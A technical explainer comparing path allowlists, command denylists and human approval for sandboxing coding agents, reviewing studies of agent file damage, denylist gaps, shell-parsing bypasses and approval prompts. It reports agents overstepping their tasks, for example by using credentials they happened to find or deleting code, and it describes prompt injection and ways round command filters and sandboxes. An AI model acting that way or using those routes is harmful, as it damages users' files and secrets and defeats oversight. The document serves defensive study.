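# Sandboxing coding agents with a list of permitted paths, compared with command denylists and human approval

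## What a coding agent can reach and three ways to limit it

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Software developers use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to write code, run tests and fix failures, often on their own computers and under their own user accounts. An agent run this way can delete or read anything its user can, including keys and tokens unrelated to the task.

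There are three common ways to limit such an agent. With a path allowlist, the operating system lets the agent open only the files and directories on a list. With a command denylist, the program around the model refuses any command on a list of forbidden ones. With human approval, that program stops and asks a person before it acts. Each method applies at a different moment, so we begin with what happens on the machine when someone gives an agent an ordinary job.

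### From a request to a running process

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a project directory (the agent's workspace) and types "run the tests". As OpenAI explains to developers, a model can only propose shell commands, and another program has to run them.

That program is the harness. It sends the model the request and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments. Here the model names the shell tool, which runs command-line programs, and the argument is the command that starts the project's tests. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, may ask the developer to approve it, and passes it to a shell. When the tests finish, the harness returns their output to the model, which may reply with another tool call. This cycle is called the agent loop, and a session may repeat it hundreds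 of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

The shell in turn starts a test runner as a child process, meaning a program started by another program. The test runner starts workers, which may start a compiler, a local database or a setup script that nobody has read in years. Each child process normally begins with its parent's user identity and a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named settings that sometimes include access tokens. When any of these programs requests a file, the operating system checks the program's user identity, which is the developer's. As an earlier version of the study by Zhong and colleagues concludes, the core of the operating system therefore cannot distinguish the agent's accesses from the user's own.

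The harness, meanwhile, has received only one line of text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project with a malicious dependency (a library the project relies on). The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, a file that logs its holder in to other machines, and changes the user's shell settings. This happens even though nobody mistyped anything and the model did nothing unusual. An approval prompt, in which the harness asks a person to allow or refuse the action, would have shown a routine build command.

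Harnesses also have built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files. The harness runs these tools in its own code, so it can check the path in every call. This check does not cover the shell tool, which can reach the same files.

### What the home directory holds

Most of what a developer would hate to lose or leak is in the home directory, the user's personal directory, which programs find through the environment variable HOME. It usually contains SSH keys, tokens for code-hosting and cloud services, settings for editors and other tools, caches of downloaded packages, and ordinary documents and photographs. It also contains the shell's startup files, which run each time a new terminal opens, so a bad change to them takes effect later, possibly after the agent has stopped running.

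A test run can have good reasons to reach outside the workspace. The test runner may look up the user's settings, the package manager may read its cache, and on many machines the compiler is installed under HOME. A test of a command-line program may write a settings file where the program normally keeps it. In the reports they collected, Zhong and colleagues also found programs reading user configuration, package managers writing to directories shared between projects, and people working across several directories at once. A limit that blocks everything outside the workspace will therefore stop some legitimate work.

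### Mistakes, widened tasks and prompt injection

An agent can do damage with these rights in ways that have little in common except the result.

A coding agent sometimes issues a mistaken command because the model misreads the request, or reads it correctly but gets the command wrong. In one report that the Wisconsin group collected, faulty quoting in a single command wiped a whole drive. In another, the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive.

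Sometimes an agent understands the request but does more than it was asked. One agent searched the whole home directory when asked to find a file in the project, and another deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, calls this "overeager behavior" and distinguishes it from honest mistakes. Its examples are an agent using a credential it happened to find and deleting something it judged to be in the way. The company considers such actions hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving, even though they go beyond what the user authorised.

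Someone other than the user can also steer an agent away from the user's instructions by placing text in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the web page as text in the same context, and it may follow instructions on the page. In the Wisconsin reports, injected text led agents to leak secrets and give attackers lasting access to the machine.

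The three cases respond differently to a refusal. A mistaken command has no goal behind it, so a rule that blocks the usual form of the mistake may well be enough. An agent that has widened its task still has a goal after the refusal and may reach it by another route. With prompt injection, an attacker can choose wording that avoids whatever the rule looks for. Instructing the model to behave safely is not enough in any of these cases. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the Visual Studio Code documentation, states that instructions guide behaviour but do not enforce it. Writing from the attacker's perspective in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) likewise says that if a model emits a dangerous tool call, it is up to the harness to prevent the unintended action.

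### Three choices behind every limit

Anyone designing a limit has to decide whether the system should permit, refuse, or ask about an action that no entry on the list covers. They also have to decide whether the system checks the text of the command or the file that a program actually tries to reach, and whether a fixed rule, a person, or a model makes the decision.

These choices are independent for most purposes. (One tie remains: a system that asks about unlisted actions needs a person or a model to answer.) The three common approaches occupy these positions:

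| Approach | Unlisted action | What the rule looks at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | Permit | Command text | Fixed rule |
| Human approval | Ask | Usually command text | Person |
| Path allowlist | Refuse | File reached | Fixed rule |

A command denylist and a path allowlist differ both in what they check, command text or files, and in how they treat anything not listed. An argument that "allowlists beat denylists" may therefore be an argument for checking files instead of text. The other two combinations also exist. A command allowlist refuses any command it does not name, or refers it for approval, but still checks only text. A path denylist checks files but leaves open any file that someone forgot to list.

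According to Plaskett, Claude Code's auto mode sends each tool call to a classifier model that tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic would make auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. YoloFS, a filesystem that the Wisconsin group built, asks a person about the file instead of the command.

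Products also combine these methods. As of May 2026, Claude Code checked its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applied the first rule that matched. Beneath these rules, it could also use a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a process and its children can reach. Visual Studio Code separates approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines what resources the process can reach once it is running. OpenAI's *Local shell* distinguishes them less carefully, telling developers to either sandbox shell commands or filter them through strict allow and deny lists, as if either could replace the other.

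### Two principles from 1975

The case for refusing access by default is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers, two of which are directly relevant to the table above.

Saltzer and Schroeder call one of their design principles fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and quickly noticed, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If a path allowlist omits a directory that a coding agent needs, a test soon fails with a permission error, but a command missing from a denylist produces no symptom until an agent runs it.

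The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies to the second choice, what the rule looks at. A filter on command text checks once, when the command starts, and the test runner's child processes may then open thousands of files unchecked. A rule that the operating system applies whenever a program opens a file comes much closer to complete mediation, but still falls short if it covers only the shell tool. In Visual Studio Code, for instance, the built-in read and edit tools run outside the process sandbox and go through separate permission checks, so both sets of checks have to work.

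Saltzer and Schroeder drew two further requirements from complete mediation that do not fit coding agents well. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, but an agent makes requests under its user's identity. Designers should also be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, as the "don't ask again" button on an approval prompt does.

None of this proves that a path allowlist is better. The two authors were writing about machines with many human users, and they described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be designed so that people use it routinely and correctly. A sandbox that blocks too much may violate this principle, because its user can switch it off.

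### The study of 290 reports

The broadest evidence on what goes wrong in practice comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers dropped duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

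They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack path, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. To label causes and effects, they analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An agent applied those definitions to all 290 reports, while the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own.

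The impact percentages are based on the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding those where the relevant fact was unknown. Harm reached beyond the project in 42% of them: system files in 15%, user files in 14% and secrets in 13%. A sandbox that confined the agent to its workspace would not have helped in the other 58%. Of the cases with known recoverability, 40% were not fully reversible, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups. These figures include some demonstrations by security researchers as well as losses that users suffered.

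The earlier version of the paper attributes 65% of all damage to shell commands. It does not give the count behind that figure, and the published version omits the figure. The figure is plausible, since the shell tool can do nearly anything, but it deserves less weight than the rest.

For causes, the researchers used all 290 reports and allowed several causes for each.

| Role | Reports | Main causes, with number of reports |
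|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Wrong action 130; instructions not followed 56; prompt injection 21 |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Guardrail failed 147; fixed policy too loose or too strict 130 |
| User | 105 (36%) | Everything approved automatically 80; uninformative approval prompt 31 |

The wrong actions include 76 in which the model pursued a different goal, 50 in which it widened the scope of the task and 27 in which it used a tool incorrectly. Ordinary errors thus appear far more often in these reports than attacks. The number of harness-side causes depends more on how the categories are drawn. The earlier version counted 226 rather than 218 from the same 290 reports.

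### Why the reports give no incident rate

These figures are shares of a collection of bad outcomes, so the 40% is not an agent's chance of doing permanent damage. Calculating a rate would require the number of sessions in which the same thing could have happened, which nobody has published alongside the reports. Coding agents have millions of users, and the 158 confirmed incidents could be nearly all the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them.

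Uneven reporting also skews the shares. People are more likely to write up a lost drive than a file they restored in ten seconds, which probably inflates the share of permanent losses. Silent leaks, by contrast, are probably undercounted. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the affected user noticed, the user never did, and those cases became public only because security researchers reported them. Claude Code's 97 cases against Cursor's 37 don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since the products differ in how many users they have and how readily those users file public issues.

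The same caution applies to the three ways of limiting an agent. Among the harness failures, the researchers counted 77 reports in which the shell tool escaped rules set for built-in tools, 52 in which a filter on command text missed the effect of a command, and 41 in which a sandbox was either too strict for the work or too loose inside its own boundary. These counts don't show that sandboxes work best, because only two of the six harnesses examined switched one on by default, so sandboxes had fewer chances to fail. Data of this kind also include almost no successes, since a deletion that a sandbox refused leads, at most, to a complaint about the sandbox.

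## Lists of forbidden and approved commands

The harness checks the text of each command against a command list before running anything. Most coding agents have three kinds of entry. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an allow rule lets it run without asking, and an ask rule sends it to a person or, in some products, a model to decide. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested the deny rules in a large set of real lists and found that they worked poorly, though how much that matters depends on what people want the rules to do.

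### Which rule wins

A command can match several rules at once, so the harness has to apply them in a set order. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a more specific rule gets no priority. If a developer denies every command of a cloud provider's tool but allows the one subcommand that lists files, Claude Code still refuses to run that subcommand. To make an exception, the developer has to narrow the deny rule.

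Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, which still described the feature as experimental in June 2026. This gives the same result as in Claude Code. Docker's agent instead checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*. A command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule therefore runs without a prompt in Docker's agent, while Claude Code asks the user first. Someone who moves a set of rules from one product to another could lose some prompts without seeing an error.

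In Chen and Lin's general model, a command that no rule covers goes to the person or the judge, so a command missing from the denylist doesn't always run. Chen and Lin still treat the denylist as the main safeguard, because users approve 93% of the requests they see.

One line of shell text can contain several commands. Claude Code splits the line, runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and refuses the whole line if any part is denied. Codex splits a line only when it consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line uses variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as a single command. Both methods are meant to stop a forbidden command from running because it shares a line with an approved one, and both depend on the harness separating commands in the same places as the shell.

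### Rules match text, operations change the system

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a test that takes a program and its list of arguments and returns true or false. A denylist blocks a command when any of its rules returns true, so the decision depends only on the text of the command.

An operation is a function *o* that changes the state of the system, for example the filesystem, from *s* to *s′* = *o*(*s*). Two programs perform the same operation if they leave the same state behind, even if they work differently internally. Chen and Lin count text sent to the screen as part of the state, so printing a file is also an operation.

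With these two definitions, they can say what it means for a list to block an operation:

- *L* blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*.
- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks every command on the machine that performs *o*.
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o* and misses at least one other.

(The formula for "fully blocked" in the June 2026 preprint contains a stray negation. The sentence that explains the formula gives the meaning in the list above.)

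Their worked example comes from the Claude Code settings of an open-source project. The denylist has six rules, each of which forbids running one common program for displaying or searching text on any file with ".env" in its name. These files usually hold a program's settings, often including passwords and tokens, and the developers evidently wanted to stop the agent from printing those secrets. The six rules only partly prevent this, because other standard programs, including some that people normally use for something else, can print the same file when given suitable arguments, without exploiting a bug.

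Claude Code also has deny rules for reading a given path, which come closer to controlling the read itself. They cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file. Anthropic explains that they do not cover a search of a whole directory that never names the file, or a script that opens the file.

### How ShellSieve tests a denylist

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from project settings on GitHub, or about eight rules per list. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The Claude Code lists were a random sample from more than 24,000 repositories. Most of the projects are small, and only 80 of the 1,709 had 100 or more stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub.

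The tool ShellSieve uses a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to suggest what programs can do, then checks each suggestion by running it. It covers seven file operations: printing, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. The model reads a program's documentation and proposes arguments that would make the program perform one of these operations without help from other programs. ShellSieve does this for the programs on each denylist and for those installed on a reference Debian Linux machine.

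ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox on new files and checks the result. To test printing, it puts a marker in a file and looks for that marker in the program's output. To test deletion, it checks that the file is gone. If the proposal fails, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times. A bad proposal can make ShellSieve miss a gap, but should not make it report one that isn't there.

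In the last step, ShellSieve looks for other installed programs that perform the same operations as a list's forbidden commands. If it finds one that the list doesn't block, the list is incomplete for that operation.

Of the lists that blocked a given operation, 69.0–98.6% did so incompletely, depending on the operation. The rate of incomplete blocking was above 44.4% at every level of project popularity and above 46.2% for each of the three agents. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of them, too few to show that well-known teams write better lists.

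Chen and Lin also counted how many programs the author of an incomplete list would have to add:

| Operation | Average number to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Print a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change ownership | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The differences between rows matter more than the paper's headline suggests. To stop an agent from changing file permissions, a user needs to add about three entries, which is a quick edit. Keeping the agent from printing a secrets file takes more than 200, and the user has to revisit the list whenever a newly installed package adds programs. All these numbers come from one standard machine image, and Chen and Lin regard them as lower bounds because the model will have missed some programs. They also left out network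 operations, so the study does not measure how well a denylist stops an agent from sending a secret elsewhere.

Vendors' lists also have gaps. Chen and Lin experimentally reconstructed a list built into Claude Code's auto mode, which names 19 commands that can run arbitrary code, such as language interpreters and shells. Claude Code sends these commands to its classifier even when a user's allow rule covers them. The list omitted a utility that comes with every Unix-like system and can start a shell. This omission affects fewer cases than a missing deny rule would, because it matters only if the user's own rules already allow the utility. Chen and Lin reported it to Anthropic, and the review was still under way when they published.

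### Why the lists have gaps

The simplest explanation is that the people who wrote the lists don't know these programs exist. Chen and Lin tested this using Debian's public popularity ranking as a proxy for how well known a program is. Less popular programs were more likely to get past the lists for every operation except deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

People who write denylists may also leave a versatile program off on purpose, because they want the agent to use it for something harmless. The 35 programs that could perform several of the seven operations were gaps in a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), although the effect is small on the paper's scale. Chen and Lin count this explanation as confirmed too, but the comparison doesn't really test whether anybody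 left a program off deliberately. A program that performs four operations has four chances to be a gap in any list, so it would be a gap in more lists even if every omission were an oversight.

Chen and Lin rejected a third explanation, that a program's apparent purpose hides its ability to perform the operation. They checked short community-written help pages that list each program's common uses. Among programs whose page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Chen and Lin conclude that most of the missed programs are openly documented as able to perform the operation. That doesn't follow from the percentages alone. Most programs can't perform a given operation, so the second group is probably much larger, and 5.7% of it could be more programs than 40.1% of the first.

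### What the author of a denylist wanted

Surveying the people who wrote the lists would help assess all three explanations, but Chen and Lin didn't interview any of them. ShellSieve infers what an author wanted from what the list blocks. It assumes that people who care about an operation will have blocked at least one command that performs it, and that they keep their lists short because long ones get in the way of work. An author therefore probably meant to block whatever the list blocks.

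This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the denylist's author wanted to block *every* way of performing the operation. Suppose an agent once deleted the wrong directory, and the developer denied the command it had used so that the accident wouldn't happen again. There are dozens of other ways to delete a file, but a model that is tidying up may rarely choose them, and the developer may not mind if it deletes a temporary file with one of them. ShellSieve would count this denylist as incomplete even if it did everything the developer wanted.

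Anthropic describes its own rules similarly. A deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against pushing code to a shared repository misses some other ways of writing the same command. Anthropic refers readers to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however a command is written.

Even if a denylist is meant only to prevent accidents, the six rules about secrets are probably inadequate, because an agent trying to read a secret may use another program when one is blocked. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's commands and has read the denylist, which is realistic when the list is in the same public repository as the code. Such an attacker needs only one gap, so the range of 69.0–98.6% is the relevant measure. For accidents, the relevant number is how often models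 produce a harmful command that the list misses, which ShellSieve doesn't measure.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, come closer to measuring the practical effect of a list. They planted misleading or malicious material in the environments of 23 coding tasks and ran the tasks with individual security settings switched on and off, using one model in six harnesses. Command denylists and allowlists both reduced the harmful effects. Agents completed slightly less work with an allowlist than without one, and slightly more with a denylist. The gain with a denylist may be noise, since it is hard to see why refusing commands would help an agent finish its work.

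Lists with gaps can therefore still prevent harm. But the planted material was the same whether a list was on or off, so the benchmark doesn't test attackers who adapt to a particular list. Zhu and colleagues also found that in some tasks, permitted commands could still perform a forbidden operation.

### Why an approved command is not an approved effect

If a command allowlist omits a harmless command, the agent has to ask for unnecessary approval or is refused, the kind of mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. The agent also can't run a newly installed program without approval until a rule permits it.

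A list of approved commands still consists of program names and argument patterns, and a program can do more than its name suggests. Some programs used to inspect files can also write their output to a file the caller chooses or start another program. An environment variable set at the front of a command can have similar effects. The shell can also redirect any program's output into a file. Approving the project's test command also allows whatever the tests do, even if the agent has just rewritten them.

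A rule can limit approval of a program to certain arguments, but Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. Its example is a rule meant to restrict a download program to one website. The rule fails to match if the same request puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Programs that run other programs are a bigger problem, because a wildcard after the program's name approves any command that follows.

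Claude Code handles some of these cases with a built-in list of exceptions. For example, a rule that allows a common file-search program doesn't automatically approve the options that delete files or run other programs. This is useful, but the list is still a denylist, of options instead of programs, and its author can forget an entry just as easily.

### ParseGap and the second reading of a command

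*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a preprint from November, measured how often such checks approve a command that then does something forbidden. Li reported the faults to the affected vendors and maintainers on 22 November with a 90-day disclosure period, and left details of the unpatched ones out of the preprint.

The eight products were Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex. Claude Code is not among them. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. In all eight, a checker interprets the command text and, if it approves, the harness passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it again by its own rules. A command that the checker interprets as harmless can therefore do harm when the shell runs it.

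ParseGap gives each test command to the vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, to a real Bash shell in a container without network access. It records which programs start and which files change, and counts a violation when the checker approves a command whose recorded effects break the policy. Li calculated violation rates only over commands that had a forbidden effect, so malformed commands that do nothing don't affect them. The main policy was read-only and allowed 18 inspection programs, six read-only version-control commands and restricted forms of two other programs.

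Some violations came from parsing errors. In two products, a bug in a shared parsing library caused the checker to detect only one command where Bash ran two, so it never applied the deny rules to the command it missed.

More often the checker interpreted the command as the shell did, and the problem was what an approved program did with its arguments. Li built 55 such cases from the programs' manuals. All eight checkers approved some of them. The strictest approved 9, the loosest approved 47, and six approved at least 39. One product with 15 handwritten guards for individual programs still approved 20.

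On a broader set of 968 adversarial commands, the products approved between 0.9% and 45.9% under the read-only policy. When Li tried a policy that combined a broad allowlist with deny rules, the approval rate rose in six products, to as much as 87.0%, and stayed the same in the other two. Li still scored these results against the read-only policy, so part of the increase may come from actions that the looser policy was meant to permit, and the test is not quite a direct comparison of allowlists with denylists.

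The three checkers with the lowest approval rates on those 968 commands also referred between 11% and 23% of 161 harmless read-only commands to the user. The other five referred fewer than 4%.

Li then ran the complete products with two current models. At least one forbidden effect occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model. In 14 of them the product had restriction rules, while the other two involved a product that permits shell commands by default when it runs without a user present. In most of these trials, Li asked the agent directly to run the test command. The trials show that the gaps exist in the finished products as well as in isolated checkers, but they don't measure how often an agent would hit one in ordinary work. In a smaller set of trials, Li put the instruction in a project's README file instead, and two products produced the forbidden effect in 12 of 18 attempts.

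Across all the tests, Li traced the violations to two permissive default modes and 15 faults. Seven of the faults involved parsing, and five involved arguments, environment variables or redirection.

### An allow rule that switches off the sandbox

Codex was the only product in the study whose operating-system sandbox Li also tested, so Li could run the same cases against a check of the command text and a check of file access. On its own in read-only mode, the sandbox let through none of the 55 argument cases and none of the 28 cases that tried to change files in the workspace.

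Li then added allow rules for the inspection programs and left the sandbox setting at read-only. Codex approved 39 of the 55 cases and 15 of the 28, and it runs approved commands without the sandbox. In all ten live trials with two models, the forbidden effect occurred and Codex never started a sandbox process.

Li classes this behaviour as a defect, but OpenAI had already documented it. OpenAI defines the "allow" decision as running the command outside the sandbox without prompting, and elsewhere recommends rules for specific exceptions to the sandbox. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI itself uses such rules for common, harmless development commands.

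The rule works as documented, but it is easy to misuse. A developer might select read-only mode and then allow a few programs for looking at files. Both choices seem cautious, but every command that matches an allow rule runs outside the read-only sandbox, including any that the text check wrongly allows. The same can happen at an approval prompt, because adding a command to the allow list there saves a rule for future sessions. In Codex it is safer to write allow rules only for programs that cannot work inside the sandbox, which excludes most inspection programs.

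The two zeros cover only lasting changes to files. Li excluded the reading of secrets from the study, so a sandbox that let an agent read a private key would still have scored zero.

### ShellPlan and its price

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation. It translates the command once into a structured plan that records each program, its arguments and any redirection. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash and refers everything else to the user. If the plan passes the policy, ShellPlan starts the programs directly through the operating system without passing the text to a shell.

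For each of 20 common utilities, Li specified the options and the number of file names that ShellPlan accepts, rather than listing dangerous options. If a program can take an extra file name and write to it, the specification leaves out that form. ShellPlan checks the arguments again after filling in variables and wildcards. The specifications matter because an earlier prototype without them still approved 32 of the 55 argument cases. ShellPlan also leaves any sandbox switched on.

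Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has approved. Li also proves limits on which files and programs an approved plan can affect, assuming that the specified utilities behave as described and that files and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy.

In the static tests, ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 attack cases. Li also compared it with other gates in a benchmark of ten models, with no person available to approve anything:

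| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Tasks with unsupported syntax completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 |
| Model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 |

Agents completed 19 fewer of the 100 tasks with ShellPlan than without a gate. Fifteen of those 19 were tasks whose prompts deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard tasks and 56 of 60 overall, often by rewriting a refused command. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate. Nobody was available to approve referred commands, so the benchmark probably overstates the loss for a developer at the keyboard, who would be interrupted to approve them instead.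 ShellPlan's checks took about a millisecond per task, compared with roughly six seconds for the model acting as judge.

Interpreting the perfect security score calls for some caution because Li designed both the defence and much of the test. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security faults before Li froze the version in the table. A further review found that the frozen version could still let an agent write to some version-control metadata when it allowed writes to the workspace.

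ShellPlan did worse on commands from recorded agent sessions than on the standard tasks. It approved 343 of 456 read-only steps from one collection of sessions and 0 of 108 from another, where every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li expects that tracking the current directory would fix this.

Test commands are a harder problem because the proof about files and programs doesn't extend to test runners and build tools, which run the project's own code. When Li's policy for the first collection also allowed a test runner, ShellPlan approved 398 commands, 44 of which had effects that the read-only policy forbids. All 44 were authorised test runs that ShellPlan had interpreted correctly.

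## Asking a person before the agent acts

When no rule determines whether a command may run, the harness usually prompts the user, and the agent waits for an answer. Protection then depends on the user telling harmful requests from harmless ones, often while busy with something else.

### What a prompt shows and leaves out

Most approval prompts for shell commands show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of 59 papers and 21 production systems. Prompts for file edits can be more helpful because the harness can show which lines will change.

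The same build command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes the usual command in two workspaces. In one, it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other, the build file makes it delete the source code and the repository's history. The two approval prompts are identical, so even a user who reads them carefully can't tell which one is dangerous.

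An approval prompt can also leave out what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file. Some steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden because of how the agent made the file, but the prompt doesn't include that history.

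To judge a request properly, a reviewer needs to see the command's exact arguments, the files and network addresses it will touch, where any outgoing data came from, and whether the effects can be undone. Showing the original instruction also helps, since the user may have typed it an hour ago.

The effects are the hardest of these to supply, because the surest way to learn what a script does is to run it. Wu, Chen and colleagues run it in a container with the network switched off, record what happens, and restore the earlier state if the action is rejected. In one recorded case, a script that was supposed to check dependencies read a file of credentials and tried to open network connections. The summary of its effects was 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 kilobytes for the raw record. Their system gives the summary to a model, but a harness could also show it to a person.

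### The case for asking

A person can judge a command by what they meant the agent to do, information that neither a command list nor a sandbox has. The same command to delete a directory may be what the user wanted in one case and a disaster in another. Developers seem to use this knowledge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 67.3% of the 107 who answered the permission questions said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One of the 18 people interviewed for the paper described an agent that asked to delete the C drive even though it was working in a confined environment.

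The other advantage of a prompt is that it comes before the effect, and some effects can't be reversed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output misses many errors and that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so people have to supervise while the agent is running. This applies strongly to coding agents, because a leaked key leaves no trace in the code that a developer later reviews.

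There is some direct evidence that people stop bad actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised. Some came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. Anthropic also concedes that a user who carefully approves every action by hand may lose some safety by letting its classifier model decide instead.

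### What the 93% figure can and can't show

The same post is the source of the most quoted figure on this subject, that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic gives no sample size, period or description of the users. The post is undated, though papers that cite it give 2026. The post describes a time when Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Willison reports that Anthropic has since planned to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so the people who still see prompts may differ from those the figure covers.

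Anthropic mentions the 93% alongside approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, and other researchers have taken it as a sign of the same thing. They may be right about the fatigue, but the number doesn't establish it. Suppose users receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and approve 930. Two very different reviewers fit:

| | Reviewer who catches all 10 | Reviewer who catches none |
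|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless requests approved | 930 | 920 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 | 70 |
| Total approved | 930 | 930 |

The two also refuse nearly the same share of harmless requests, 6.1% and 7.1%, so that rate wouldn't distinguish them in practice. A flawless reviewer and a distracted one who refused ten requests at random would both approve 99% of the requests.

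The share of *harmful* requests that users refuse would decide the matter, but only alongside the share of harmless requests they refuse, because a user who refuses everything would also refuse every harmful request. To calculate both, a researcher must know which requests were harmful without relying on the users' answers, either by planting some or by having experts label a random sample of the approved ones. Anthropic's 52 actions can't be used for this. They include only actions that somebody noticed, and the company doesn't say how many an employee denied and how many it found later.

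### What reviewers catch in controlled studies

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from a simulated agent. The researchers planted six harmful requests, which violated the user's instructions, among six harmless ones. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
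|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they were shown more information, but they took longer and refused more harmless requests. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is much less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last design than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

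Of the 1,000 requests above, a reviewer who behaved like the volunteers with the shortest prompt would approve about 913, including five or six of the 10 harmful ones. A reviewer can therefore have an approval rate close to Anthropic's and still catch nearly half of the harmful requests, which is between the two extremes in the first table. This is only an illustration, because the volunteers' tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and half of the requests were malicious. Someone who sees one bad request in a hundred will probably look less closely.

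*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. They spent an average of 142 seconds each, or about eight seconds per prompt.

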